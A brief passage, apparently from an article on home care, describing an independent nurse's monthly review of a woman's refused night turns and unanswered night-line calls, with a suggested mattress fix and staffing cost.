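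At the end of the month, a nurse who doesn't work for the provider goes through the records. The woman refused 11 of the 30 turns scheduled for about two o'clock but none of those at six, when she is usually awake. A mattress that spreads her weight better might let her sleep through the earlier turn. Four calls to the night line also went unanswered, which will be harder to fix because the provider may have to pay a second person to stay awake.
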